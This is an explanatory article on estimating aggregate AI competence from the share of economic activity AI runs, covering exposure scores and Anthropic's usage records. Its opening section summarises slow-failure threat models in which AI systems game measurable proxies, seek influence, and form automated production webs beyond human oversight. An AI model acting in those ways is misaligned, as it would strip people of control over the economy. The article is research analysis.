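# Measuring aggregate AI competence by the share of economic activity that AI runs

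## What is aggregate AI competence, and why look for it in the economy?

Aggregate AI competence is what all deployed AI systems can get done together, given their tools, the connections between them and the institutions around them. AI tests usually measure something narrower, such as a benchmark, which scores one AI model or one agent (a model that acts through software tools) on a fixed set of tasks under controlled conditions. A high score is evidence about that one system, but it doesn't show how much of a country's accounting, lending or purchasing AI could do. To estimate that, some researchers propose measuring the share of economic activity that AI accounts for, whether counted in code, working hours, transactions, decisions or output.

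One reason to measure aggregate AI competence is to assess slow-failure scenarios, catastrophes in which humans gradually lose influence through widespread reliance on AI, without a sudden takeover. These scenarios depend on what a whole population of AI systems can do, which tests of single models may not show. They had reached general news coverage by October 2026, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

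### Three slow-failure scenarios

An early version is the first part of Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts by observing that trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure easily and soon. A campaign can test which messages win Bob's vote for Alice, but it can't test whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and other goals, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

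Institutions already use measurable proxies for their goals, such as profit for value to customers and a low number of complaints for public safety. As optimisation gets stronger, the proxies track those goals less well. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and complaints fall because the police suppress them. People repair the measures for a while, but eventually the repairs become too complex for human reasoning and rely on trial and error, aimed at some other easily measured target. Christiano thinks there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong, not least because many of them really are getting richer.

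In this story, AI has to beat human reasoning at hitting measurable targets in a great many places at once, but it doesn't need a plan of its own. The first part of the essay works without systems that seek influence, which the second part adds. Christiano, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". The result would be "some collective system much more powerful than humans", and people could no longer reverse the change, regardless of how capable any one employee was.

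Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, tells a more industrial story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software companies sell an assistant that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The mostly automated firms, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, begin to trade mainly with one another, and one of them builds an engineering assistant that improves the management software. Critch calls the result a "production web", a set of companies that can operate with no outside input. They abandon human currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Eventually the companies use up or destroy resources that people need but machines do not, such as arable land and drinking water.

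Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks automating themselves rather than being bypassed by other firms, as in the first version. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives every version, regardless of which company or system takes each step. AI must be able to manage, engineer, negotiate and run physical production well enough to link suppliers and customers in a closed loop. But a fully automated firm that served its shareholders faithfully would need the same abilities, so evidence that AI has them is not enough to distinguish a good outcome from a bad one.

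*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest account. It named the scenario in which AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state, so that these no longer serve human interests. Its premise is that these systems serve people tolerably well because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines outcompete people in nearly every role, including decision making, art and companionship, that dependence ends, and votes and consumer choices lose much of their influence. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to competitors that do not. This can happen even if each AI system does what its owner asked.

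Kulveit and colleagues hold that humans could lose influence without any single transformative advance in AI. In all three stories, AI replaces people job by job, and at each job a system only has to be better or cheaper than the person now doing it. AI therefore needs only modest competence at each job, but across a very wide range of jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while AI was excellent at software but poor at negotiation or repairs, Critch's web would still depend on humans for that work. Whether the scenarios hold therefore depends on how wide a range of work deployed AI can do competently, which is an empirical question.

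### Competence, capability, adoption and power

Aggregate competence can exceed the capability of the best single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a financial analysis. One agent coordinates the job, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and a fourth runs code to find the trends. The coordinator then writes the summary. The group can produce the analysis although no member could do it alone. The paper suggests that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a group of agents with complementary skills, and that there might be no clear moment when it arrives.

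*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an operator can tip a population of agents into system-wide coordination by improving only the layer between them, for example by routing tasks better or reducing the noise in their messages. Because the agents themselves don't change, "per-agent capability evaluations will not detect" the shift. The size of the effect in real deployments is an open question.

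Aggregate competence can also fall far short of the best system's competence. A laboratory may keep its strongest model in-house, and a model on general sale may lack access to the records it needs. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to stay sparse while agents are costly to deploy. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products built on it, and their adoption, and he sees a big gap between models and products.

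Adoption, meaning how many people or firms use AI, is another separate quantity. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed US workers and found adoption "widespread but shallow". AI reaches many occupations and tasks, but within most of them fewer than half of the workers use it. Two people doing much the same job face the same technology, so if only one of them uses AI, the difference reflects habits, employers and tastes more than what AI can do. Adoption can also overstate competence, because a firm can buy AI that does its job badly.

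The scenarios are ultimately about power, and competence is only one ingredient of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and the authority behind them. In that analysis, permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. A retailer, for example, may let software set every price in its shops and still be able to switch it off. Whether growing use erodes that ability is a separate dispute.

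### The indicators in *Gradual Disempowerment*

No laboratory can test the whole population of deployed AI systems. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring networks of agents directly, tracking the hardest tasks that groups complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and the formation of stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data. That would require access to agent traffic across many companies. Some economic records already exist, and they provide a rough test of competence. If firms keep using AI for a job that their competitors pay people to do, the AI is probably doing it well enough for the price. Two of the three scenarios also begin in the economy.

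To estimate human disempowerment in the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP alongside labour's share. They would treat AI as a category distinct from both labour and capital, which would be difficult because existing accounts have no such category. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centric industries.

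Their cultural measures include the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by AI, the number and depth of relationships between humans and AI, and changes in how culture passes from person to person. They also call for testing whether leading AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies, and for monitoring deployed systems and their influence on users more closely. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and security services; and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They expect losses in one domain to spread to the others, so they also suggest looking for early warning signs of feedback loops and monitoring AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation.

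The list is a research agenda without formulas or thresholds, and its items do not all measure the same thing. The persuasion tests benchmark single models. The share of corporate decisions measures how much decision-making people delegate to AI. Legislation can become more complex without any AI involvement. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish helpful assistance from the displacement of human influence. The meaning of a high reading on most of these measures depends on that distinction.

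### From what AI could do to what AI runs

A simple formula helps to keep the measures apart. It is an expository device and not an established statistic:

AI-run share = sum over tasks of (w × f × u × d)

Here w is the task's weight in the economy, such as its share of working hours or wages. The feasible share, f, is the part of the task that AI could do. Of that part, u is the share for which people use AI, and d is the share of those uses that they delegate fully, so that AI acts or decides without a person deciding the individual case. Fully delegated activity is AI-run. If a person uses AI but still decides or finishes the work, the activity is AI-assisted.

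The table shows an invented economy with three groups of tasks. Exposure is w × f, use is w × f × u, and the last column is the full product.

| Task group | w | f | u | d | Exposure | Use | AI-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and data work | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.0% | 7.2% | 3.60% |
| Office work | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 28.0% | 8.4% | 1.68% |
| Physical and in-person work | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
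| Whole economy | 1.00 | | | | 42.0% | 16.1% | 5.53% |

AI can do 42% of the work in this economy, people use it for 16.1%, and it runs 5.5%. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures. A newspaper writing only about software and data work could also report that AI runs 36% of it (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). That group is a tenth of the economy but accounts for about two thirds of the work AI runs.

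The figures also change for different reasons. If better robots raise the feasible share of physical work from 0.1 to 0.5, exposure rises from 42% to 62%, but the AI-run share rises only from 5.5% to 6.5%, because few people in that group use AI yet. If instead no model improves but offices stop checking AI's work, so that full delegation there rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the AI-run share rises from 5.5% to 8.9% and exposure stays at 42%.

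Headline figures from real surveys diverge in a similar way. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports nationally representative US surveys, found in August 2026 that 60.8% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI and that 40.5% of employed respondents used it for work. Yet workers spent only 5.3% of all working hours using it, and the time it saved came to 2.1% of working hours. Someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same in the 40.5% as someone who used one all day. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. It reported that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

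None of these numbers measures the share of economic activity that AI runs. The 5.3% counts the hours of people who are using AI, so it mostly captures AI-assisted activity. An agent that handles refunds overnight while nobody is working adds nothing to that figure.

The gap between f and u can be large even where AI is strongest. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared ratings of which tasks language models could speed up with records of which tasks its customers used Claude for. In computer and mathematical occupations, raters judged that language models could speed up 94% of tasks, while the usage records covered 33%. Legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checking can all limit use. For example, raters judged that a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it.

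The formula counts AI only where it is competent, but people also use it where it is not. Anthropic found that 3% of Claude use fell on tasks that the raters had marked as not feasible. The ratings reflect models of early 2023, which probably explains some of this use, but firms can also hand over work that AI does badly. In the invented economy, AI cannot do 30% of office work, which is 12% of all activity. If firms used AI for a fifth of that work and fully delegated half of those uses, the measured AI-run share would rise from 5.5% to 6.7%, and AI would be doing nearly a fifth of its work incompetently. Buyers who notice will stop paying, which is why continued payment counts as evidence of competence. This evidence is weakest in the situation that Christiano describes, where profits and reported satisfaction keep rising while the service gets worse.

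## What do occupational exposure scores measure?

Estimates of the feasible share, f, usually come from occupational exposure scores. A score is roughly the proportion of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), and Anthropic used them in the comparison with its usage records. Later studies have tested how much the scores depend on the rater and whether they predict where people use AI.

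### How raters score a task

The tasks come from O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The edition that Eloundou and colleagues used lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations, along with 2,087 broader work activities. The tasks are more informative than the activities because the same activity can be very different in two jobs. For example, a casino cashier and an online merchant both carry out financial transactions, but the cashier hands over money in person and the merchant sends an email.

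Raters asked whether access to AI would at least halve the time that a worker of average expertise needs for the task, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. They then chose one of four labels:

- **E0:** AI would not halve the time, or the task requires a lot of in-person contact.
- **E1:** A language model alone would halve it, through an interface such as ChatGPT.
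- **E2:** The model alone would not, but additional software built on it could, such as a tool that searches a company's records.
- **E3:** The model would need to work with images as well as text.

Eloundou and colleagues labelled many of the items themselves. They also used annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, and they had GPT-4 label items using similar instructions. The human annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations.

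Human raters and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1. They would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because both gave the label to only about 15% of tasks. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22, but it rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 were counted together. The two sets of ratings therefore matched fairly well on which tasks AI might eventually help with, but poorly on which ones a chatbot could already speed up.

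Three formulas turn the labels into a score for an occupation:

alpha = E1

beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2

zeta = E1 + E2

E1 and E2 are the weighted shares of tasks with each label, and E2 includes E3. Tasks that O*NET marks as core count twice as much as supplemental ones. Alpha is a lower bound and zeta is an upper bound. Most later research uses beta, which gives half credit to tasks that need extra software because someone has to invest in that software first.

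The table scores an invented occupation, a letting coordinator at an estate agency.

| Task | Type | Weight | Label | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write adverts for vacant flats | Core | 0.25 | E1 | 10% |
| Answer tenants' questions from lease records | Core | 0.25 | E2 | 20% |
| Show flats to applicants | Core | 0.25 | E0 | 60% |
| Translate notices for tenants | Supplemental | 0.125 | E1 | 5% |
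| Copy details from scanned references | Supplemental | 0.125 | E3 | 5% |

Alpha is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. The E2 and E3 tasks have a combined weight of 0.375. Beta counts half of that weight and comes to 0.56, while zeta counts all of it and comes to 0.75. Studies often count an occupation as exposed if its score is above 0.5, and the coordinator qualifies on beta. But the coordinator spends most of the week showing flats, and weighting the tasks by hours instead reduces beta to 0.28 and zeta to 0.40. Eloundou and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their own results, where barbers came out as reasonably exposed because the scores ignored how important each task was to the job.

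Even the hours-weighted score probably overstates the share of the job that AI could do. If AI exactly halved the time for every exposed task, a zeta of 0.40 would mean saving 20% of the coordinator's hours. Eloundou and colleagues found in their labelling that when a task met the threshold, AI could usually do the core of it or nearly all of it, so the feasible share is probably between 20% and 40%.

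On the human ratings, the average occupation scored 0.14 on alpha, 0.30 on beta and 0.46 on zeta. About 19% of US workers were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, had no exposed tasks.

### Earlier indices from patents and abilities

Before ChatGPT, researchers had to infer exposure less directly. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured the overlap between descriptions of job tasks and the text of patents. If AI patents often mention diagnosing diseases, for example, then a job that involves diagnosis scores highly. Webb first tried the method on software and industrial robots, and found that employment and wages had fallen in the occupations most exposed to them. Low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software, and high-wage jobs to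 AI.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) started from human abilities instead. They asked 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether particular AI applications could be used for each of 52 abilities in O*NET. They combined the answers into scores for 774 occupations and rescaled the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure models, describes this method.

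Neither index can supply a value for f. A patent may never lead to a working product, so overlap with patents is weak evidence that AI can do a task. A Felten score of 1 means an occupation is one standard deviation more exposed than average, which doesn't translate into a share of its work. If AI became better at everything, the average score would still be 0.

The two indices also disagree about which jobs are exposed. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between them. Indices designed with language models in mind agree more closely. Schaal's own index scores tasks on features that should make them easy to automate, such as plentiful training data, and has a correlation of 0.72 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

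### How measurement choices change the count

Published figures usually report how many workers are in exposed occupations. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested how much that count depends on how researchers build the score. Seven AI models rated 18,796 O*NET tasks, on the assumption that workers had a current AI system able to browse the web and use office software. The models rated every task twice, once without context and once with news and research about AI, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to base the label on whichever part of the task takes the most time. Mouchel and colleagues then combined the ratings both by averaging the models equally and by weighting them to match recorded use of Claude.

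The choice of how much credit to give E2 and E3 tasks mattered most. Beta gives them 0.5. The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that scored above 0.5. Both 2026 columns use the ratings made with context.

| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | 2026 ratings, equal weights | 2026 ratings, weighted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
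| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The same 2023 labels can give 5.5 million or 74.1 million exposed workers. The context also changed the count. At half credit, the equally weighted 2026 ratings put 39.0 million workers above the line with the context and 69.0 million without it. Scores for individual occupations also changed a lot. Between the 2023 ratings and the 2026 ratings weighted to Claude use, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

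Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give software that doesn't exist yet, because the answer depends on the index's purpose. The question is easier for aggregate competence, at least in principle, because the definition covers deployed systems and their tools. A task should therefore get full credit if a working tool is in use and none if nobody has built one.

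*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing products. The researchers catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools and used language models to infer from each tool's description which occupational skills it could perform, with people reviewing the results. They weighted the skills by wages and estimated that AI could perform work worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. A narrower version for computing and technology jobs, the Surface Index, came to 2.2%. The larger figure could be too high because it assumes that a skill AI has shown in one occupation transfers to others, but it also excludes work that robots could do. The estimates rely on product descriptions, which don't show whether the products work.

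The choice of AI rater also has a large effect. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, gave nine models the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation group, and applied the results to British survey data. The models' rankings largely agreed, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Similarly, when Henseke and colleagues raised the time-saving threshold from 25% to 50%, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, while the ranking barely changed.

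*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates 894 occupations by whether AI could learn their tasks through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. The levels of these scores also depended on which model did the rating.

### Do people use AI more in exposed jobs?

A good feasibility score should at least predict where people use AI. Henseke and colleagues tested this on 5,762 British workers surveyed in 2023 and 2024. Within broad occupational classes, a worker one interquartile range higher in exposure (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) was 22.6 percentage points more likely to report using AI software. The difference fell to 14.9 points after the researchers controlled for whether the worker also used automated machinery, decision-support software and information-sharing technology.

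About a third of the link therefore reflects differences in how much digital work people do. The adjustment may go too far, since working on a computer is part of what makes a task feasible for AI. The link could still be overstated, because AI raters and workers may have absorbed the same public discussion of which jobs AI affects. That would lead the raters to score those jobs higher and make the workers more inclined to describe their software as AI. Henseke and colleagues can't measure this bias, because all nine raters could share it.

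In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) compared exposure with adoption in 141 US occupations. They scored each occupation for four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and agents. The scores for the last three stages correlated at 0.40 to 0.57 with the share of workers who reported using generative AI. Changes in the score between stages correlated more strongly with that share, at 0.71 to 0.77. Dominski and colleagues explain that subtracting an earlier score removes lasting features of the work and leaves what the new generation of AI added.

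But this advantage is over their own levels, not over older indices. In the same comparison, the 2023 zeta scores reached 0.73 and a language-model version of Felten's index reached 0.70. Scores from 2023 still ranked occupations well in surveys from August 2025 to May 2026.

Exposure scores are worse at distinguishing among individual tasks. Mouchel and colleagues took pairs of tasks, one with recorded Claude use and one without, and calculated how often the 2023 score was higher for the task with use. It was higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But the usage measure discards any use of Claude on tasks that scored below 0.5 in 2023, which inflates this result. Among tasks scoring 0.5 or more, the 2023 score was right only 54% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the 2026 ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) likewise warns that a measure built partly from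 theoretical exposure can't serve as independent evidence of adoption.

To test their scores, Chopra and colleagues sorted US states into three groups by Claude use and again by the Surface Index. 69% of states landed in the same group both times, including 8 of the 13 leading states and 9 of the 13 lagging ones. Random sorting into three equal groups would match about a third of states. However, the test covers only the technology jobs behind the 2.2% figure, and it isn't surprising that states with many programmers use Claude a lot. The 11.7% estimate, which depends mostly on administrative, financial and professional work, has no equivalent check.

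All these tests check whether the scores put occupations in the right order. If every score were half as large, the correlations with adoption would be the same. An estimate of aggregate competence also needs the level, meaning how much of the economy's work AI can do, and that level varies widely with the rater, the threshold and the credit given for extra software. The evidence supports using exposure scores to say that AI can do more of a paralegal's job than a roofer's, but it gives little support to any particular national total.

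### From separate tasks to aggregate competence

Even perfectly accurate scores would leave out much of aggregate competence, because raters judge each task separately. Suppose AI can find suppliers, compare quotes, draft a contract and approve an invoice. A firm that hands the whole purchase to AI also needs the right information to pass between steps and a way to notice if the supplier goes bankrupt halfway through. O*NET may not list this coordination and monitoring. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks depend on earlier ones and that a task list may omit tacit skills. They write that their analysis would be largely invalid if dividing jobs into tasks misrepresents how people work.

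A task can also pass the time-saving test even if AI makes errors that a person has to fix. If AI drafts ten letters and gets one wrong, a worker who checks them may still finish in half the time. Errors matter much more when nobody checks. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the sequence succeeds only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A production web like Critch's would need AI to complete such sequences repeatedly without help, and an E1 label is not evidence that it can.

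A task can also score high even if nobody has handed the decision over to AI, or could. In one worked example from the instructions to raters, a doctor prescribing medication gets an E2, although according to the explanation a person must still make the final decision. Prescribing would therefore count towards exposure even if AI only ever assisted with it. Exposure scores don't measure the other two factors in the earlier formula, use (u) and full delegation (d).

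Some of the omissions make the scores too low. Another worked example, negotiating a contract, gets an E2, partly because many people would have to adopt new tools before AI could do it. Eloundou and colleagues found that human raters and GPT-4 had trouble with tasks like this, which depend on several people changing their habits. Adoption is less of an obstacle if AI already acts for the other party. Companies that mostly trade with other automated companies could also drop some tasks, such as arranging staff shifts. A score based on what AI could do for one worker, with everyone else's habits unchanged, may therefore underestimate what many AI systems could do together.

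### How quickly scores age

The 2023 instructions asked raters to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year unless the user supplied it. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the results describe an early-2023 language model doing separate tasks with verifiable outputs, and that others often leave out these limits when they reuse the scores. An earlier paper by Mouchel and colleagues, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), describes exposure scores as measurements "whose validity decays rapidly".

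Dominski and colleagues score exposure on a 100-point scale. The average rose from 12 before generative AI to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. The share of tasks scoring 50 or more grew from 8% with chatbots to 41% with agents. They date the widespread use of chatbots at work to March 2023 and that of agents to January 2026, so this share grew fivefold in less than three years.

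One response is to measure what AI could do in principle. Schaal's index and *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* both estimate which work AI could automate or learn. Such scores may go out of date more slowly, but they are less informative about what deployed systems can do now.

The alternative is to keep re-estimating the scores. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index for this. Their program collects new evidence about AI, rates a task again if the most relevant evidence has changed, and publishes a dated version each time. This should pick up new abilities that the news and research cover, although that coverage is thin for physical work. The description of the AI system that raters have in mind also needs regular updating.

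Exposure scores can also change because the raters are replaced. Henseke and colleagues gave older and newer models the same instructions and found no general rise in scores from older to newer models. Average exposure was 0.40 when rated by Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.38 when rated by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.29 when rated by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone who had re-estimated exposure with each new Gemini model would have reported a fall of more than a quarter while AI was improving. To avoid this, researchers can keep the same raters for the whole series, or have old and new raters score the same tasks so that they can separate a change in AI from a change in the raters. Dominski and colleagues had the same three models rate all four stages, but the models' ratings still differed on how much agents had added.

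Re-estimation also can't remove the ceiling in the original labels. The letting coordinator's adverts are E1 whether AI halves the time needed to write them or writes and posts every one unattended. The score would therefore stop rising just as AI moved from assisting with the work to running it. Dominski and colleagues partly avoid this by also asking whether AI could complete each piece of a task to a professional standard without a person. That rating rose most between reasoning models and agents. It is closer to the competence that slow-failure scenarios require, but it is still produced by a language model from a written description, without testing any AI on the work.

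## What do records of AI use show about the work handed to AI?

Researchers study what people use AI for through the records of the companies that sell it. These records imperfectly measure the two factors that exposure scores leave out, use (u) and full delegation (d). One of the most detailed series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic began in early 2025 and last updated in June 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft have also published studies of their products.

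### How a conversation becomes a statistic

For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million records from its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Both samples came from a single week in November 2025. The chat sample mostly represents consumers, and the API sample mostly represents businesses. Anthropic switched to continuous sampling in the June 2026 edition.

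A Claude model then reads each transcript and answers set questions about it. Researchers see only the combined results, and they drop any group, such as one task in one country, with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 accounts. This protects users' privacy, but a task with "no recorded use" may still have a little use.

Next, the model matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US occupational database behind the exposure scores. The most common task in November 2025, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6% of chat. Because the match depends on the subject of the conversation, regardless of who is having it, students' requests for help with coursework are counted as part of a teacher's job. These requests are the main reason educational instruction was the second-largest category in chat, at 15%.

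Finally, the model labels how the person and Claude worked together:

- **Directive:** the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- **Feedback loop:** the user hands over a task and gives Claude feedback as needed.
- **Task iteration:** the user and Claude work on the task together.
- **Learning:** the user asks for information or an explanation.
- **Validation:** the user asks for feedback on their own work.

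Anthropic groups directive and feedback-loop conversations as automation and the other three types as augmentation. The automation share is the percentage of all conversations that fall in the automation group.

A session can count as automated even when a person still makes every decision that matters. Anthropic's examples are "translate this document" and a request to edit an email, followed by a request to make it more casual. The user will normally read the result and decide whether to send it. Much of the chat use counted as automation is therefore AI-assisted activity, so the automation share overestimates d.

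### The five primitives

In January 2026 Anthropic added five measures that it calls economic "primitives", meaning simple, foundational facts about each use of Claude:

- **Task complexity:** how long the task would take a person with and without AI, and whether the conversation covers several tasks.
- **Human and AI skills:** whether the user could have done the task alone, and how many years of education someone would need to understand the prompt and the response.
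- **Use case:** work, coursework or personal use.
- **AI autonomy:** how much decision-making the user delegates to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- **Task success:** whether Claude completed the task, in the judgement of the Claude model reading the transcript.

Autonomy is the closest of these to delegation, and it can vary independently of automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, because the user hands over the whole task, but Claude has very little to decide.

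Business traffic shows the same combination on a large scale. In November 2025, about three quarters of API records counted as automated, compared with 45% of chats, yet API users gave Claude less autonomy on average. Firms seem to hand over many narrow, tightly specified steps. Claude's assessed success rate was also lower in the API (49%) than in chat (67%), probably in part because chat users can correct Claude and try again. Still, Claude appears to fail more often in the more automated traffic, so a high automation share is weak evidence of competence.

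### Has automation increased?

| Data from | Automation share in chat | Automation share in the API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | No data |
| August 2025 | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | About 75% |

The August figures come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025). It was the first edition in which automation exceeded augmentation in chat, mainly because the share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39%. By November that share had fallen to 32%. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, had encouraged people to collaborate with Claude more.

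A change of classifier could also explain the fall in the automation share between August and November. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to label the August conversations. When they relabelled the same conversations with an older model, Sonnet 3.7, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. Anthropic switched again, to Sonnet 4.5, for the November data. The fall was about as large as the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 on the same conversations, so it may not reflect any change in behaviour. The rise before August is better supported, because directive use still increased when Appel and colleagues used the older classifier.

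The API figure is high partly because each record contains only one prompt and one response, with no data linking it to earlier exchanges. If an employee has ten exchanges with Claude inside a company's own software, the sample may include one of them, and that one may look as if the employee handed over the whole task.

In February 2026, augmentation rose slightly in chat and automation "decreased sharply" in the API (Anthropic, March 2026). By then a large part of the API sample came from Claude Code, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task. The drop in automation may reflect this change in the sample more than firms taking work back from AI.

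The automation share also does not rise steadily as AI use matures. Appel and colleagues found that countries with more Claude use per person had lower automation shares, even after adjusting for the tasks people brought to Claude. Ranking countries by this share to show how far AI had taken over their work would place light users ahead of heavy ones.

### Why the share can fall while automated work grows

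Suppose people hold 100 sessions with an AI system in January and hand over the task in 50 of them. In December they hold 300 sessions and hand over the task in 135. The automation share has fallen from 50% to 45%, but the number of automated sessions is 2.7 times as high. The other sessions, in which the AI assists, have risen from 50 to 165, and the falling share shows only that they grew faster than the automated ones.

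For slow-failure scenarios, the relevant measure is automated work as a share of all economic activity, most of which involves no AI. If those sessions took place in an economy with 10,000 tasks each month, automated tasks grew from 0.5% to 1.35% of the total.

Growth on this scale is realistic. Business users sent three times as many requests to large reasoning models in December 2026 as seven months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's samples can't show such growth, because each contains a million conversations however much people use Claude.

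A shift in usage between products can also raise the overall automation share even as the share falls on each product. Suppose chat and the API each carry 100 sessions, with the August automation shares of 49% and 77%. Then 126 of the 200 sessions are automated, or 63%. If API traffic triples and the shares fall to 45% and 75%, 270 of the 400 sessions are automated, or 67.5%. Coding has been moving from Claude's chat service to its API, so a fall in the chat figure alone is hard to interpret.

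A task's share of AI sessions is also a poor measure of the share of time people spend on it. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reported that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it.

### Is use spreading to more kinds of work?

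Slow-failure scenarios require AI to be competent across many kinds of jobs, so the range of tasks people use it for matters as much as how much they use it. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of chat use in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, which appears to be a quick move towards broader use.

Much of the change has other causes. Some coding moved from chat to the API. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use grew from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Questions about sports results and the weather became more common. In the API, the share of the ten most common tasks grew from 28% in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026, even though Claude Code splits up jobs, which makes coding look more varied than it is.

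Anthropic also tracks the share of jobs that have had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in its data. This share reached 49% in the January 2026 report, up from 36% in earlier work, and barely changed in the next report. It is cumulative, so it can't fall even if people stop using Claude for some tasks. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, which suggests that people were using Claude more evenly across familiar tasks and seldom for new ones.

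### How much does Claude decide?

The June 2026 edition compares autonomy scores for Claude Code with those for ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. Anthropic then separated two possible reasons for the gap. People might use Claude Code to produce different things, such as apps, which involve more decisions than translations do. Or they might delegate more when producing the same things.

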